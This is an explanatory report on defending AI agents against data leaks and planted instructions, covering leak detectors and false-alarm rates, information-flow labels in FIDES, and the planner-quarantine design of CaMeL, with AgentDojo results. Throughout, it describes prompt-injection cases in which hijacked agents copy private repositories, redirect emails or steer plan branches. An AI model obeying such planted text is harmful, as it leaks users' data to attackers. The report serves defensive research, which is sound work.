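Few researchers have measured DLP methods on agents, and most of the available tests use invented data. The most detailed is by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*. They wrote 1,000 scenarios set in healthcare, finance, law and business. Each had a store of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needed about three. They ran the scenarios on GPT-4o and four other models of that generation, and tested their detectors on 1,000 segments of the agents' recorded activity:

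| Detector | Leaks caught | Harmless segments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% |
| Markers, patterns and a language model as judge | 93% | 4.8% |

The simpler methods missed most leaks because the agents had reworded the data. For example, an agent might say that a patient was being treated for diabetes without giving the diagnostic code. The researchers classified 82% of the leaks they detected as rewordings. The judge was a small open model, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

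Other tests found much more verbatim copying. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), human labellers judged that 100 of 200 agent outputs disclosed sensitive content. Exact matching had found 88 of those 100. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a customer's age, gender, income and occupation, usually with a fake compliance memo demanding that the model include these details in a tool call. The model copied at least one detail word for word in 60 of 120 sessions, including 40 of the 90 sessions with instructions to limit or withhold the details.

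Exact matching therefore caught from under a fifth to almost nine-tenths of leaks, depending on the set-up. The type of output may explain part of the gap, since models are more likely to copy a value when filling in a form field than when writing a message, where they tend to rephrase. If so, matching should do better on structured tool calls than on emails. Even in a form, it would miss a private value that only influences a choice, such as an income that determines which product tier the agent selects.

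Language models are better at recognising reworded leaks. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of agents that pass work to one another, used a model as a judge alongside a list of forbidden phrases. On the outputs that people had checked, the judge caught 95–98% of leaks, and more than 97% of its alerts were correct. The phrase list also worked well on some of the outputs, but only because the researchers had compiled it after reading all 144 of those outputs. A company cannot do that for messages its agents have not yet written. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives its checking model both the protected records and the outgoing text so it can compare them.

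The inspection also has to cover the channels where data leaks. In one of El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, a filter on the agent's final replies cut leaks in those replies from 48% of runs to 1%, but had no effect on leaks through messages between agents or through their shared memory. When the researchers applied similar filtering to those internal channels in 120 scenarios, leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. This result is close to a best case, because the filter had a list of every private field and of the fields each task needed.

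Slow leaks are even harder to catch. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 conversations in which an agent gave away a secret a little at a time. Searching each message for the secret caught none of them, and decoys caught 6%. A score that added up suspected leakage over the whole conversation caught 90%, though the researchers call this small test preliminary. A limit on how much an agent may send also works by keeping a running total.

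### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents send 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10 are leaks, and its detector catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. On an average day it will:

- catch 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 leaks;
- flag 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 harmless messages.

That makes about 1,010 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. If each takes two minutes to check, the company needs about 34 hours of work a day to find nine or ten leaks.

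The test by El Yagoubi and colleagues does not show this problem, because about half of its segments were leaks. At that rate, 95% of their full detector's alerts were correct. If only 10 of a million daily messages were leaks, the same detector would raise about 48,000 false alarms a day.

The company can raise the share of alerts that are real by inspecting fewer messages. It might use labels on the data to skip messages from agents that have not opened anything confidential. It might also skip messages whose recipients are already allowed to read everything the agent opened. Suppose this leaves 20,000 messages, including all 10 leaks. The original detector then raises about 20 false alarms, and almost a third of its alerts are real.

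Matching against known records reduces the false-alarm rate itself. Suppose exact matching raises one false alarm per million messages but catches six of the 10 leaks, because the agents reworded the other four. The table compares these options, using illustrative figures for exact matching and for the narrower set of messages.

| Method | Messages inspected | Leaks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
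|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Original detector | 20,000 | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| Full detector of El Yagoubi and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 9.3 | 48,000 | 0.02% |
| Full detector of El Yagoubi and colleagues | 20,000 | 9.3 | 960 | 1% |
| Exact match with known records | 1,000,000 | 6 | 1 | 86% |

The risk of narrowing is that a leak among the 980,000 skipped messages would go unseen. If the selection wrongly excluded two of the 10 leaks, the original detector would catch, on average, 7.6 of the remaining eight. The company can estimate this loss by inspecting a random sample of the messages it normally skips.

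Another option is to run a fast detector on everything and a slower one on whatever it flags, as Hsu and Berlin intend for their classifier. If the two made unrelated mistakes, passing the original 1,010 alerts to El Yagoubi and colleagues' detector would leave about 9 real alerts and 48 false ones. In practice, detectors often misclassify the same text. A fast detector that looks only for identifiers will also miss reworded leaks, so the second detector will never check them.

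### Deciding what to do with a match

How the software responds should depend on how often that kind of match is wrong. An exact match with a protected record is strong enough evidence to block a message automatically, provided the software also checks the recipient. If Alex's assistant tries to send a customer's account number to an outside address, the software should block the message, but it should let the payroll tool receive an employee's bank details. Microsoft similarly recommends acting on a few exact matches but requiring a larger number of pattern matches.

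Pattern matches, partial fingerprints and the verdicts of classifiers or model judges are less certain, so the software should hold the messages they flag for review. The reviewer needs to see the passage that raised the alert and the recipient's name. For the reply to Marco, a model judge could show Alex the phrase "up about 11%" next to Priya's figures, and Alex could decide in a few seconds whether to send the reply. If there are more alerts than people can read carefully, the company should narrow what it inspects before it considers loosening the detector.

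Decoys are most useful for revealing that another control has failed. When one appears in an outgoing message, the software should block the message and stop the agent, and someone should trace how the decoy got there. The explanation may be innocent, such as an employee asking the agent to send an auditor a whole customer file, decoys included. A long period without decoy alerts is only weak evidence of safety, because an agent can leak real records without including any false ones.

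## Labelling data and tracking it through the agent

A filter cannot determine from the phrase "up about 11%" that it came from a confidential email. An alternative is to give each piece of data a label that records who may read it, and to carry that label forward to everything the agent produces from the data. Security engineers call carrying labels forward taint tracking. Information-flow control uses software outside the model to enforce rules about where labelled data may go. The rules depend only on the labels, so rewording or translating a text doesn't change who may receive it.

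### Labels and joins

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the theory for computers that hold files of differing secrecy. Besides the stored data and the processes that move it, the model has three parts:

- a set of labels;
- a flow rule, written *A* → *B* when data labelled *A* may flow to a place labelled *B*;
- an operation called the join, written *A* ⊕ *B*, which gives the label of anything made from data labelled *A* and data labelled *B*.

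Denning argued that the flow rule must be consistent. If *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, then *A* → *C* must also hold, because otherwise a program could do in two permitted steps what the rule forbids in one. The join of *A* and *B* must be at least as restrictive as both, but no more restrictive than necessary. Labels ordered this way form a lattice. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a file that combines medical and financial data may go only to places cleared for both.

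Consistency ensures that if every operation respects the flow rule, so does every sequence of operations. The software can therefore check one step at a time, which suits agents because nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will take.

Costa and colleagues apply the model to agents in a system called FIDES. One kind of confidentiality label in FIDES is the set of people who may read the data. Someone may read a text drawn from two documents only if they may read both, so the join of two labels is the intersection of the two sets. Microsoft works this through for Alex's inbox. Alex and Priya may read Priya's preview of the sales figures, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's email. After the assistant has read both, the label of anything it writes is:

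{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the assistant may not send him the reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The assistant could then answer Marco on its own, since he already has the figures. The software doesn't need to recognise a sales figure in either case.

Integrity labels instead track who could have influenced the data. The simplest version has two values, trusted and untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A finer version lists everyone who could have written the data. When two sources are combined, the result's label is the union of their lists, because any of those writers may have influenced it. FIDES pairs an integrity label with a confidentiality label, so Priya's email might have the label (trusted, {Alex, Priya}).

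### The tracking loop

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. Suppose that Alex's company treats email from colleagues as trusted. The basic version of the loop then runs as follows:

1. The application labels Alex's request (trusted, everyone), since it comes from a trusted source and contains no secrets.
2. The mail tool returns Priya's email with the label (trusted, {Alex, Priya}). The application adds the email to the conversation and joins the two labels, so the conversation is now (trusted, {Alex, Priya}).
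3. The tool returns Marco's email with the label (trusted, {Alex, Marco}), and the conversation becomes (trusted, {Alex}).
4. The model requests an email to Marco. The application gives the request, including the recipient and the text, the label of the whole conversation.
5. Before sending anything, the application checks the label against its policy. Marco is not a permitted reader, so the email does not go out.
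6. When a request does pass the check, the application runs the tool. It labels the result with the join of the request's label and the labels of any stored data the tool read.

The reply gets the label {Alex} even if the model didn't use Priya's email when writing it. This is cautious, but the application can't reliably determine which parts of a conversation shaped the model's output. The tracking also covers data the agent stores. If the assistant saves Priya's figures in a notes file and opens the file an hour later, the figures still have their label.

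In the formal version of FIDES, a failed check stops the task. Microsoft's later prototypes can instead ask a person to review the request.

### Two policies

Costa and colleagues give two example policies for the check in step 5. The first is about integrity. Suppose a tool call has the label *ℓ*₀ and its arguments have the labels *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₙ. The application may run a consequential action only if:

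*ℓ*₀ ⊕ *ℓ*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *ℓ*ₙ = (trusted, any readers)

In other words, nothing untrusted may have influenced the choice of action or its arguments.

The second policy protects confidentiality. Let *R* be everyone who can read a channel, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat, and let *S* be the permitted readers of the data. The application may send the data through the channel only if *R* ⊆ *S*, meaning every recipient is already a permitted reader.

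The table shows how each policy would treat four requests on its own.

| Request | Trusted-action policy | Authorised-readers policy |
|---|---|---|
| After reading only colleagues' email, the agent sends Priya's figures to Marco | Allows | Blocks |
| Following instructions in a stranger's email, the agent sends Priya's figures to the stranger | Blocks | Blocks |
| Following the same instructions, the agent deletes Alex's files | Blocks | Allows |
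| After reading a public issue on GitHub, the agent posts a reply based only on public material | Blocks | Allows |

Under the authorised-readers policy, an attacker can still hijack the agent but gains less, because the agent cannot send data to anyone not already authorised to read it. The trusted-action policy stops a hijacked agent from acting at all, but it does not prevent mistakes the agent makes in a trusted conversation, such as the reply to Marco. Costa and colleagues suggest treating a disclosure in a trusted conversation as intentional. This is reasonable if the user asked for the disclosure, but not if the model misunderstood the request.

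Requiring both policies gives the strongest protection but also blocks the harmless reply on GitHub. Microsoft's more lenient rule for the GitHub attack stops the agent from posting publicly only when the conversation is both untrusted and private. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption. Microsoft's rule is less restrictive than Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session, and it still stops the attack. But a rule that blocks only when both policies fail would let Priya's figures through to Marco if it were applied to Alex's mail.

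### What tracking guarantees

The strongest guarantee one might want is non-interference, which means that secret data never affects anything an outsider can observe. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) defines it by comparing two runs of a program that start with the same public data but may have different secrets. The program satisfies non-interference if every such pair of runs produces the same public outputs.

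FIDES proves a different property, explicit secrecy, which covers only the direct movement of data. The test for it keeps the steps of a run that moved data, such as copying a value or sending a message, and leaves out the decisions that led to them. It then replays those steps with different secrets. The run passes if the public results never change, and the system satisfies explicit secrecy if every run passes. In the notation of Costa and colleagues, *g* is the combined effect of the tool calls in a run, and *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must have the same public contents whenever the data stores *d*₁ and *d*₂ do.

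Two small programs from Schoepe and colleagues, slightly simplified here, show the difference. In both, *h* is secret:

- *If h is 0, output 1; otherwise output 2.* An observer learns whether *h* is 0, so this fails non-interference. It passes explicit secrecy, because each run outputs a fixed number and never copies *h*.
- *If h is 0, output h; otherwise output 0.* The output is always 0, so an observer learns nothing and the program satisfies non-interference. It fails explicit secrecy, because one of its runs copies *h* to the output.

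Neither property implies the other, although people usually call explicit secrecy the weaker one because it ignores leaks like the one in the first program.

Denning called a leak through copied or derived data an explicit flow, and a leak through a decision an implicit flow. Suppose Alex's assistant has a tool that fetches exchange rates from an outside website and takes no arguments. Calls to the tool contain none of Priya's figures, but if the assistant calls it only when sales have fallen, the website's operator could learn something about sales from the request alone.

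Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because non-interference would make agents almost useless. Under non-interference, an agent that had called any tool that might read confidential data could no longer call any tool with publicly visible effects. Designers of taint trackers for phones and web applications made the same choice. Schoepe and colleagues say these trackers became practical largely because they ignore implicit flows, which are hard to track. They also warn that ignoring these flows matters most for malicious code, because its author can choose which flows to exploit. An agent that obeys planted instructions poses a similar risk, because the attacker can tell it which decisions to make.

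The proof also leaves out side channels, such as the timing of requests or the length of network packets.

### Label creep

The basic loop nearly imposes the restriction that FIDES was meant to avoid, because everything the model writes after opening a confidential file carries the file's label. Suppose Alex has forty unanswered emails, each from a different person and readable only by Alex and its sender. After the assistant opens the first email, it can reply to the sender. After it opens the second, only Alex may read what it writes, so it cannot answer anyone without asking, even to confirm a meeting time. If one of the emails comes from a stranger, the whole conversation also becomes untrusted.

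This build-up of restrictions is called label creep, and it affects ordinary programs too. It is worse in agents because any word a language model reads might affect any word it writes, whereas in ordinary code a programmer can usually see which variables affect a result. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, calls this "severe taint explosion".

The easiest remedy is to keep unneeded data out of the conversation. For example, the assistant could handle each email in a new conversation. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the application already knows who will receive the reply, it can give the model only documents that person may read. For a reply to Marco, it would leave out Priya's preview. Selecting documents this way doesn't help if the agent has to read them before it can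 decide whom to write to. FIDES can also store restricted data in hidden variables, so that the model can pass the data to a tool without reading it.

#### Finding out which documents mattered

Siddiqui and colleagues also developed a way to relax a label after the model has read everything:

1. The model writes a draft using all the documents.
2. For each less restrictive label, the software keeps only the documents that the label covers and measures how well they account for the draft.
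3. It picks the least restrictive label whose documents account for the draft almost as well as the full set.
4. The model writes a new answer from those documents alone, and the software discards the draft.

The measurement uses perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text surprising. For a draft of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), where the model gives the *i*th token the probability *p*ᵢ, perplexity is:

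(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

The software accepts a smaller set of documents if it raises the draft's perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, *λ*.

Suppose the draft to Marco only confirms a meeting that he proposed. Marco's email is enough to explain the draft, so the software drops Priya's preview, the model rewrites the reply, and the label becomes {Alex, Marco}. If the draft mentions the sales figures, the model would be much less likely to write it without the preview, so the label stays {Alex}. If the software drops the preview by mistake, the new reply may be less useful, but it can't reveal the figures because the model didn't see them when writing it.

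The researchers tested this on Llama 2, an open model family from 2023. They wrote 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a less restrictive label. The smaller model found it in 17 of the 20 and the larger model in 19. With news articles, the smaller model relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible, and the larger one in only 39%. Results also depended heavily on *λ*, and the best value differed between datasets. The agent results are encouraging, but the test was small and each search returned at most two documents.

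Asking the model which documents it had used was less reliable than the search. On a harder test with 14 documents per question, the search found exactly the right combinations 86% of the time, while the larger model's own account was right 13% of the time. Newer models would probably give better accounts.

The extra runs cost money, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of documents. With only two labels, such as public and secret, the search needs very few extra runs. Attackers can interfere with the search by adding distracting text that keeps the label restrictive. This blocks useful work but does not release any data.

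Rerunning a model without an item is the most direct way to find out whether the item influenced the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a study that trains models to report such influences, treats reruns as the reference test. But it notes that removing a tool's result from an agent's loop can change the task. Some items also matter only in combination, so testing them one at a time would miss their effect.

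#### Choosing what the model may see

In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener first marks the parts of the conversation that the model's next step seems to need, and the software combines their labels. The software then hides everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one, and the model writes its next tool call from what remains. If the call breaks the policy, the software asks the user. As in the previous method, a mistake by the screener can spoil the task but cannot release hidden data.

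The team built two screeners. One is a second language model that judges which parts of the conversation matter. The other runs the conversation through a small open model, measures that model's attention to each part, and passes the measurements to a small trained classifier.

They tested both with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions. The system stopped every attack that broke its policy because it was designed to skip any call the policy did not allow. The number of tasks the agent could still complete is more informative. Under attack, it completed at most 3% fewer than an undefended agent. With no attack, the loss was 10% with the model judge and 7.4% with the attention method.

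Those averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. On tasks in the messaging app Slack, the agent completed only 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention method. Many of these tasks involve reading an outside website and acting on what it says, which the policy is designed to prevent. Relevance screening cannot help in such cases because the untrusted page really is relevant to the task. Zhong and colleagues consider these tasks unsafe without a person's approval, and the tests had no one to approve them.

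A second test covered accidental leaks, using 37 tasks that involved payments, flights and shopping. A system that asks before every tool call would have asked needlessly in 11. The judge cut that number to three, and the attention method cut it to six. Each method also failed to ask in four tasks where it should have. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, both methods roughly doubled the cost and running time.

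### How labels reach real tools

Labels are useful only if they travel with the data between tools and agents. Microsoft's prototypes put them in a metadata field that the Model Context Protocol already provides, so older software can ignore them. A label can apply to a whole message or to one part of it. For example, a request to post in a chat might be untrusted and public as a whole, while the text of the post is trusted and readable by only two people.

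A tool's server can send a policy in the same way. Microsoft's example policy for a chat tool looks up the channel's current members and compares them with the text's permitted readers. It needs to do this at the time of posting because someone may have joined the channel since the agent read the data.

GitHub's server can now attach labels if the user turns on the ifc_labels setting. According to Microsoft, it labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The developer gokhanarkan has proposed a change to the server that would give a search across several repositories the join of their labels, and would treat every issue as untrusted because users write issues. For private repositories, the better choice depends on who can file issues. If a company lets contractors or customers file them, labelling issues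 as trusted would let one of those people plant instructions.

The server's labels do not block anything by themselves. Its label package only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces the rules, according to the package's documentation (pkg.go.dev, *ifc*, 2026).

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, has an experimental mode called FIDES_IFC that can do some of the enforcing. The mode keeps one label for the whole conversation, updates it after every tool result and checks it before certain calls to GitHub's MCP server. Microsoft says the mode does not yet cover all tools and does not support other MCP servers. Someone who also connected another supplier's mail tool therefore could not rely on the mode to stop a leak by email.

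Microsoft has released a gateway for servers that do not provide labels. The gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and adds labels to the tools' results. To set it up, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy for the tool.

Microsoft also suggests setting defaults from descriptions that many tools already carry. The software could treat results from a tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted, and results from a tool that requires a login as private. A tool that only reads data within a closed system could run freely, but one that reads from the open internet could run only if its arguments were public. This would stop the assistant from searching the web for a phrase in a confidential memo. These defaults save labour but depend on the descriptions being accurate.

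*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a design that labels only the tools. A developer or administrator marks the data each tool reads and writes as high or low confidentiality, and a gateway tracks one confidentiality level for the session. In a case study of the GitHub attack, the gateway blocks the agent from opening a private repository after it has read the public issue. This is simpler than labelling every document, but it prevents some harmless work, because the agent might have read the private repository without posting anything publicly. A fixed label also doesn't fit a tool that can open both public and private repositories, so the tool has to report which kind it opened, or the developer has to split it in two.

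### Who assigns the labels, and what happens when they are wrong

Many of the necessary labels already exist. Siddiqui and colleagues note that corporate mail servers mark external email, and that services such as Google Workspace and SharePoint store document classifications and access permissions. For Alex's inbox, the software can treat each email's listed recipients as its permitted readers.

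Other labels require someone to make a decision. A tool's developer knows which parts of the tool's results an outsider can write. Zhong and colleagues would mark an email's subject and body as untrusted, but might trust the sender field because its format leaves little room for instructions. The company has to decide which sources to trust and which actions need protection. Zhong and colleagues call this an open problem and expect it to burden developers.

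If a label is too permissive, the software can leak data while following its rules correctly. One AgentDojo test showed a similar failure for integrity. Text the user had written contained a possible planted instruction, but the system did not track it because the text was labelled "trusted". Existing permissions can also make a label too permissive. If Priya saves her preview in a folder that the whole company can open, its label will include Marco, even though Priya never meant him to see it.

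Data can also lose its label when it passes through tools. Zhong and colleagues describe a messaging tool that may handle private data and another tool that returns sent messages and labels them public. An agent could send a private note to its own user, read it back as public and then pass it to anyone.

Labels that are too strict cause more visible problems than labels that are too loose, because they block legitimate work and people complain. It is therefore safer to start strict, and Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label available. However, an administrator who is tired of complaints may loosen the labels for everyone when only one folder needed correcting.

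*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, other companies and several universities, treats labels and the software that carries them as parts of a system that must work correctly for the rest to be secure. An agent that could edit its own labels could remove any restriction, so only software outside the model should be able to change them. The paper also warns that a perfectly enforced policy may not match what people wanted.

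Alex's company could base its first labels on the recipients of each email and the permissions on each file, and treat everything else as readable only by Alex. When a request is blocked, someone can check whether the label is wrong or the recipient shouldn't have the data. The company won't find overly permissive labels by reviewing blocked requests, so it also needs to check a sample of the documents the assistant can share freely.

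## Designing the agent so that untrusted text cannot direct it

Labels let software stop an agent that has read planted instructions, but by then the agent may also have lost permission to do useful work. Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A stranger's email then cannot change which tools the agent calls, and opening it does not restrict what the agent may do next.

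### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Planted instructions are a new form of an old problem. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one chose the billing file. That user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

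Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held permissions for one reason and used them for someone else's purpose. An agent that obeys planted text does the same. In the GitHub case, the outsider who filed the issue could not open the private repositories, but the agent could, and it opened them for the outsider.

The classic remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. If users had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, nobody without access to the billing file could have made the compiler write to it. Researchers who design agents use the word more loosely, for a record, attached to a value, of where the value came from and who may receive it. Software outside the model checks the record when the agent calls a tool, so a stranger's text does not gain the user's authority by passing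 through the agent.

### Separating planning from reading

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses every action, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and answers set questions about it. Ordinary software stores each answer in a variable with a name such as "summary_1". The planning model can write that name in a tool call, and the software fills in the contents when it runs the call.

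*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to an employee. The planning model can decide to find the notes, request a summary and send it, all without reading the notes. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to mail them to an outsider, the quarantined model that writes the summary may try to obey, but it cannot send mail, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary.

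A bad answer from the quarantined model can still cause a leak. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), an attacker can change the data in one action without changing the sequence of actions. If the planning model needs an email address from an untrusted page, planted text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The agent then follows its plan exactly but sends the message to the attacker.

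### CaMeL: a written plan and values with records

Google DeepMind published CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to deal with both problems. It works as follows:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The restrictions exclude, for example, loops that could run indefinitely.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
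3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns an answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter attaches a capability to every value, listing its sources and its permitted readers, and carries these records forward to anything the program computes from the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy looks at the call and at the capabilities of its arguments, and either allows the call or denies it and gives a reason.

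Suppose Alex asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him when a meeting starts. (This adapts an example from Nikolaou and colleagues.) The planning model might write:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", messages)
send_email(address, "The meeting starts at 3pm")
```

An instruction planted in the channel cannot add a fourth line, because the planning model wrote the program before anything had read the channel. It might change the address, but the capability on the address lists the channel as a source, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients will deny the last call.

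That policy also denies the call when the address really is Bob's, since the correct address comes from the same channel. The assistant would have to look Bob up in the company's own directory or ask Alex. CaMeL's policies cannot be used to tell correct data from false data when both come from an untrusted source, and someone has to decide for each tool whether that matters. In one set of test tasks, CaMeL's policy for password changes requires the new password to come from a trusted source, which few people would find inconvenient.

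The list of readers works like a confidentiality label, so it can also stop ordinary mistakes such as the reply to Marco.

Untrusted data can still affect which parts of a plan run. If the plan is to pay small invoices and refer large ones to Alex, whoever writes an invoice can choose between those outcomes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can pick any branch the planning model wrote but cannot add one, so the danger depends on how much the plan permits.

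*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from outside the team that built CaMeL, describes several practical limits of the system. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a user who pastes in text from a fraudulent message gives the attacker's instructions straight to the planning model. CaMeL also does not inspect the agent's final reply to the user. A summary might repeat a planted line such as "forward this file to the finance team", and the user might do it.

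Running two models also takes time. At one to two seconds a call, checking ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds, which is slow for a live chat but hardly matters for a task that runs overnight. Maintaining the policies may be a bigger obstacle. Each tool needs its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

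### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

CaMeL's planning model sees no tool results, even harmless ones. FIDES, the label-tracking system from Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. It hides a result only when reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on each part, such as an email's sender, subject and body.
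2. The software compares each label with the label of the conversation so far.
3. If a part would leave the conversation's label unchanged, the model reads it normally.
4. Otherwise the software stores that part in a variable, together with its label, and shows the model only the variable's name.
5. When the model uses the name in a tool call, the software fills in the contents and checks the policy.

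The model might receive the arrival time of a stranger's email, but only variable names in place of the subject and body. This keeps the conversation trusted and avoids the label creep that opening the email would otherwise cause.

Hiding values from the model also allows finer policies. The recipient and the text of a message no longer have to share the conversation's label, because the text may come from a variable the model never read. A company can require a trusted recipient while allowing the text to include material from the web.

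The model can learn what a variable contains in two ways. It can open the variable, which adds the contents to the conversation and raises the conversation's label, or it can query a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new variable.

### Three tasks worked through

Costa and colleagues use three requests to show what each part of the design makes possible. For every request, the model must choose each tool call based only on trusted input. An ordinary agent breaks this rule on all three because it reads the emails before it acts.

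**Forwarding emails.** Alex asks the assistant to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The assistant calls the mail tool, receives a variable in place of the emails, and puts the variable's name in a Slack message. This satisfies the rule because nothing in the emails affected the assistant's decision to send them or its choice of recipient. The separate check on permitted readers still applies.

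Alex asks for a summary instead of the full text. The assistant can no longer just pass the emails along in a variable, because a model has to read them to summarise them. The assistant asks the quarantined model for the summary, receives it in a new variable and sends that. The summary keeps the emails' labels. A planted instruction might make the summary empty or false, but it cannot change the recipient or trigger another action. A company that also wants to prevent misleading summaries could allow only trusted text in the message, but then the assistant could not summarise email from strangers.

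**Creating a meeting.** Alex asks the assistant to check whether any of the three emails requests a meeting and, if so, to add it to the calendar. Now the next action depends on what the emails say, so the model has to learn something about them:

1. It reads the emails into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they include a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
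3. It opens the variable that holds the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format.
5. It creates the calendar event from the variable that holds those details, without reading them.

The answer in step 2 must have a reliable format, even if its content is unreliable. FIDES uses constrained decoding, in which software limits the words a model can produce, so the quarantined model cannot reply with a sentence, whatever the emails contain. FIDES records the type of answer in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source and still reject free text.

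This relaxes the rule, since an outsider's email now influences whether the assistant creates an event. Costa and colleagues accept that because a single yes or no is very unlikely to work as a planted instruction, though it carries a little information. The sender also controls the details of the meeting, as Alex requested, but if the calendar tool sends invitations, data can also leave through the list of participants. In its tests, the team made adding participants subject to its strictest policy, which requires both a trusted conversation and permitted readers.

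The same method works when the quarantined model chooses from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. The assistant then carries out the chosen action.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues also used. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking. It also has a set of attackers' goals, called injection tasks, such as sending a malicious link to a colleague. Costa and colleagues count 36 of these, while Peters-Gill and colleagues count 35. Each security test pairs a user task with an injection task in the same setting, plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read, and checks which of the two tasks the agent carries out.

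The team used an attack that names the tools the agent should call. They ran the tests five times and averaged the results. Each task figure in the table is the mean of the rates in the four settings, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% | 44% |
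| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The checks stopped every attack whether or not the agent used hidden variables, but the variables let it complete more tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, and with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, 16 points more. Compared with an agent that had no protection, FIDES with checks completed 34 points fewer with GPT-4o and 23 points fewer with o1.

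The paper's introduction reports a much smaller loss of utility, only 6.3%, from hiding and revealing information. That figure comes from o1 with the checks switched off. The same comparison with GPT-4o, the model used in most of the tests, shows a gap of 23.7 points. Neither figure includes the tasks that the checks block, so a company considering FIDES should expect a loss closer to 23 or 34 points.

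Planted instructions somewhat narrowed the gap between the unprotected GPT-4o agent and FIDES with checks. The unprotected agent's completion rate fell from 84% to 72%, while that of FIDES stayed at about 50%.

The averages also combine very different results across settings. With GPT-4o and the checks on, FIDES raised completion from 37% to 59% in the office tasks and from 20% to 48% in Slack, but lowered it from 73% to 41% in travel. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks only slightly lowered the ordinary agent's completion rate there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, the difference in travel shrank to 7 points.

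GPT-4o made other avoidable mistakes. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, and the list made the conversation untrusted. It also confused variable names. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they will not help when the task itself breaks the policy, as when a banking task requires the agent to follow the instructions in a file.

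#### How much weight the zero can bear

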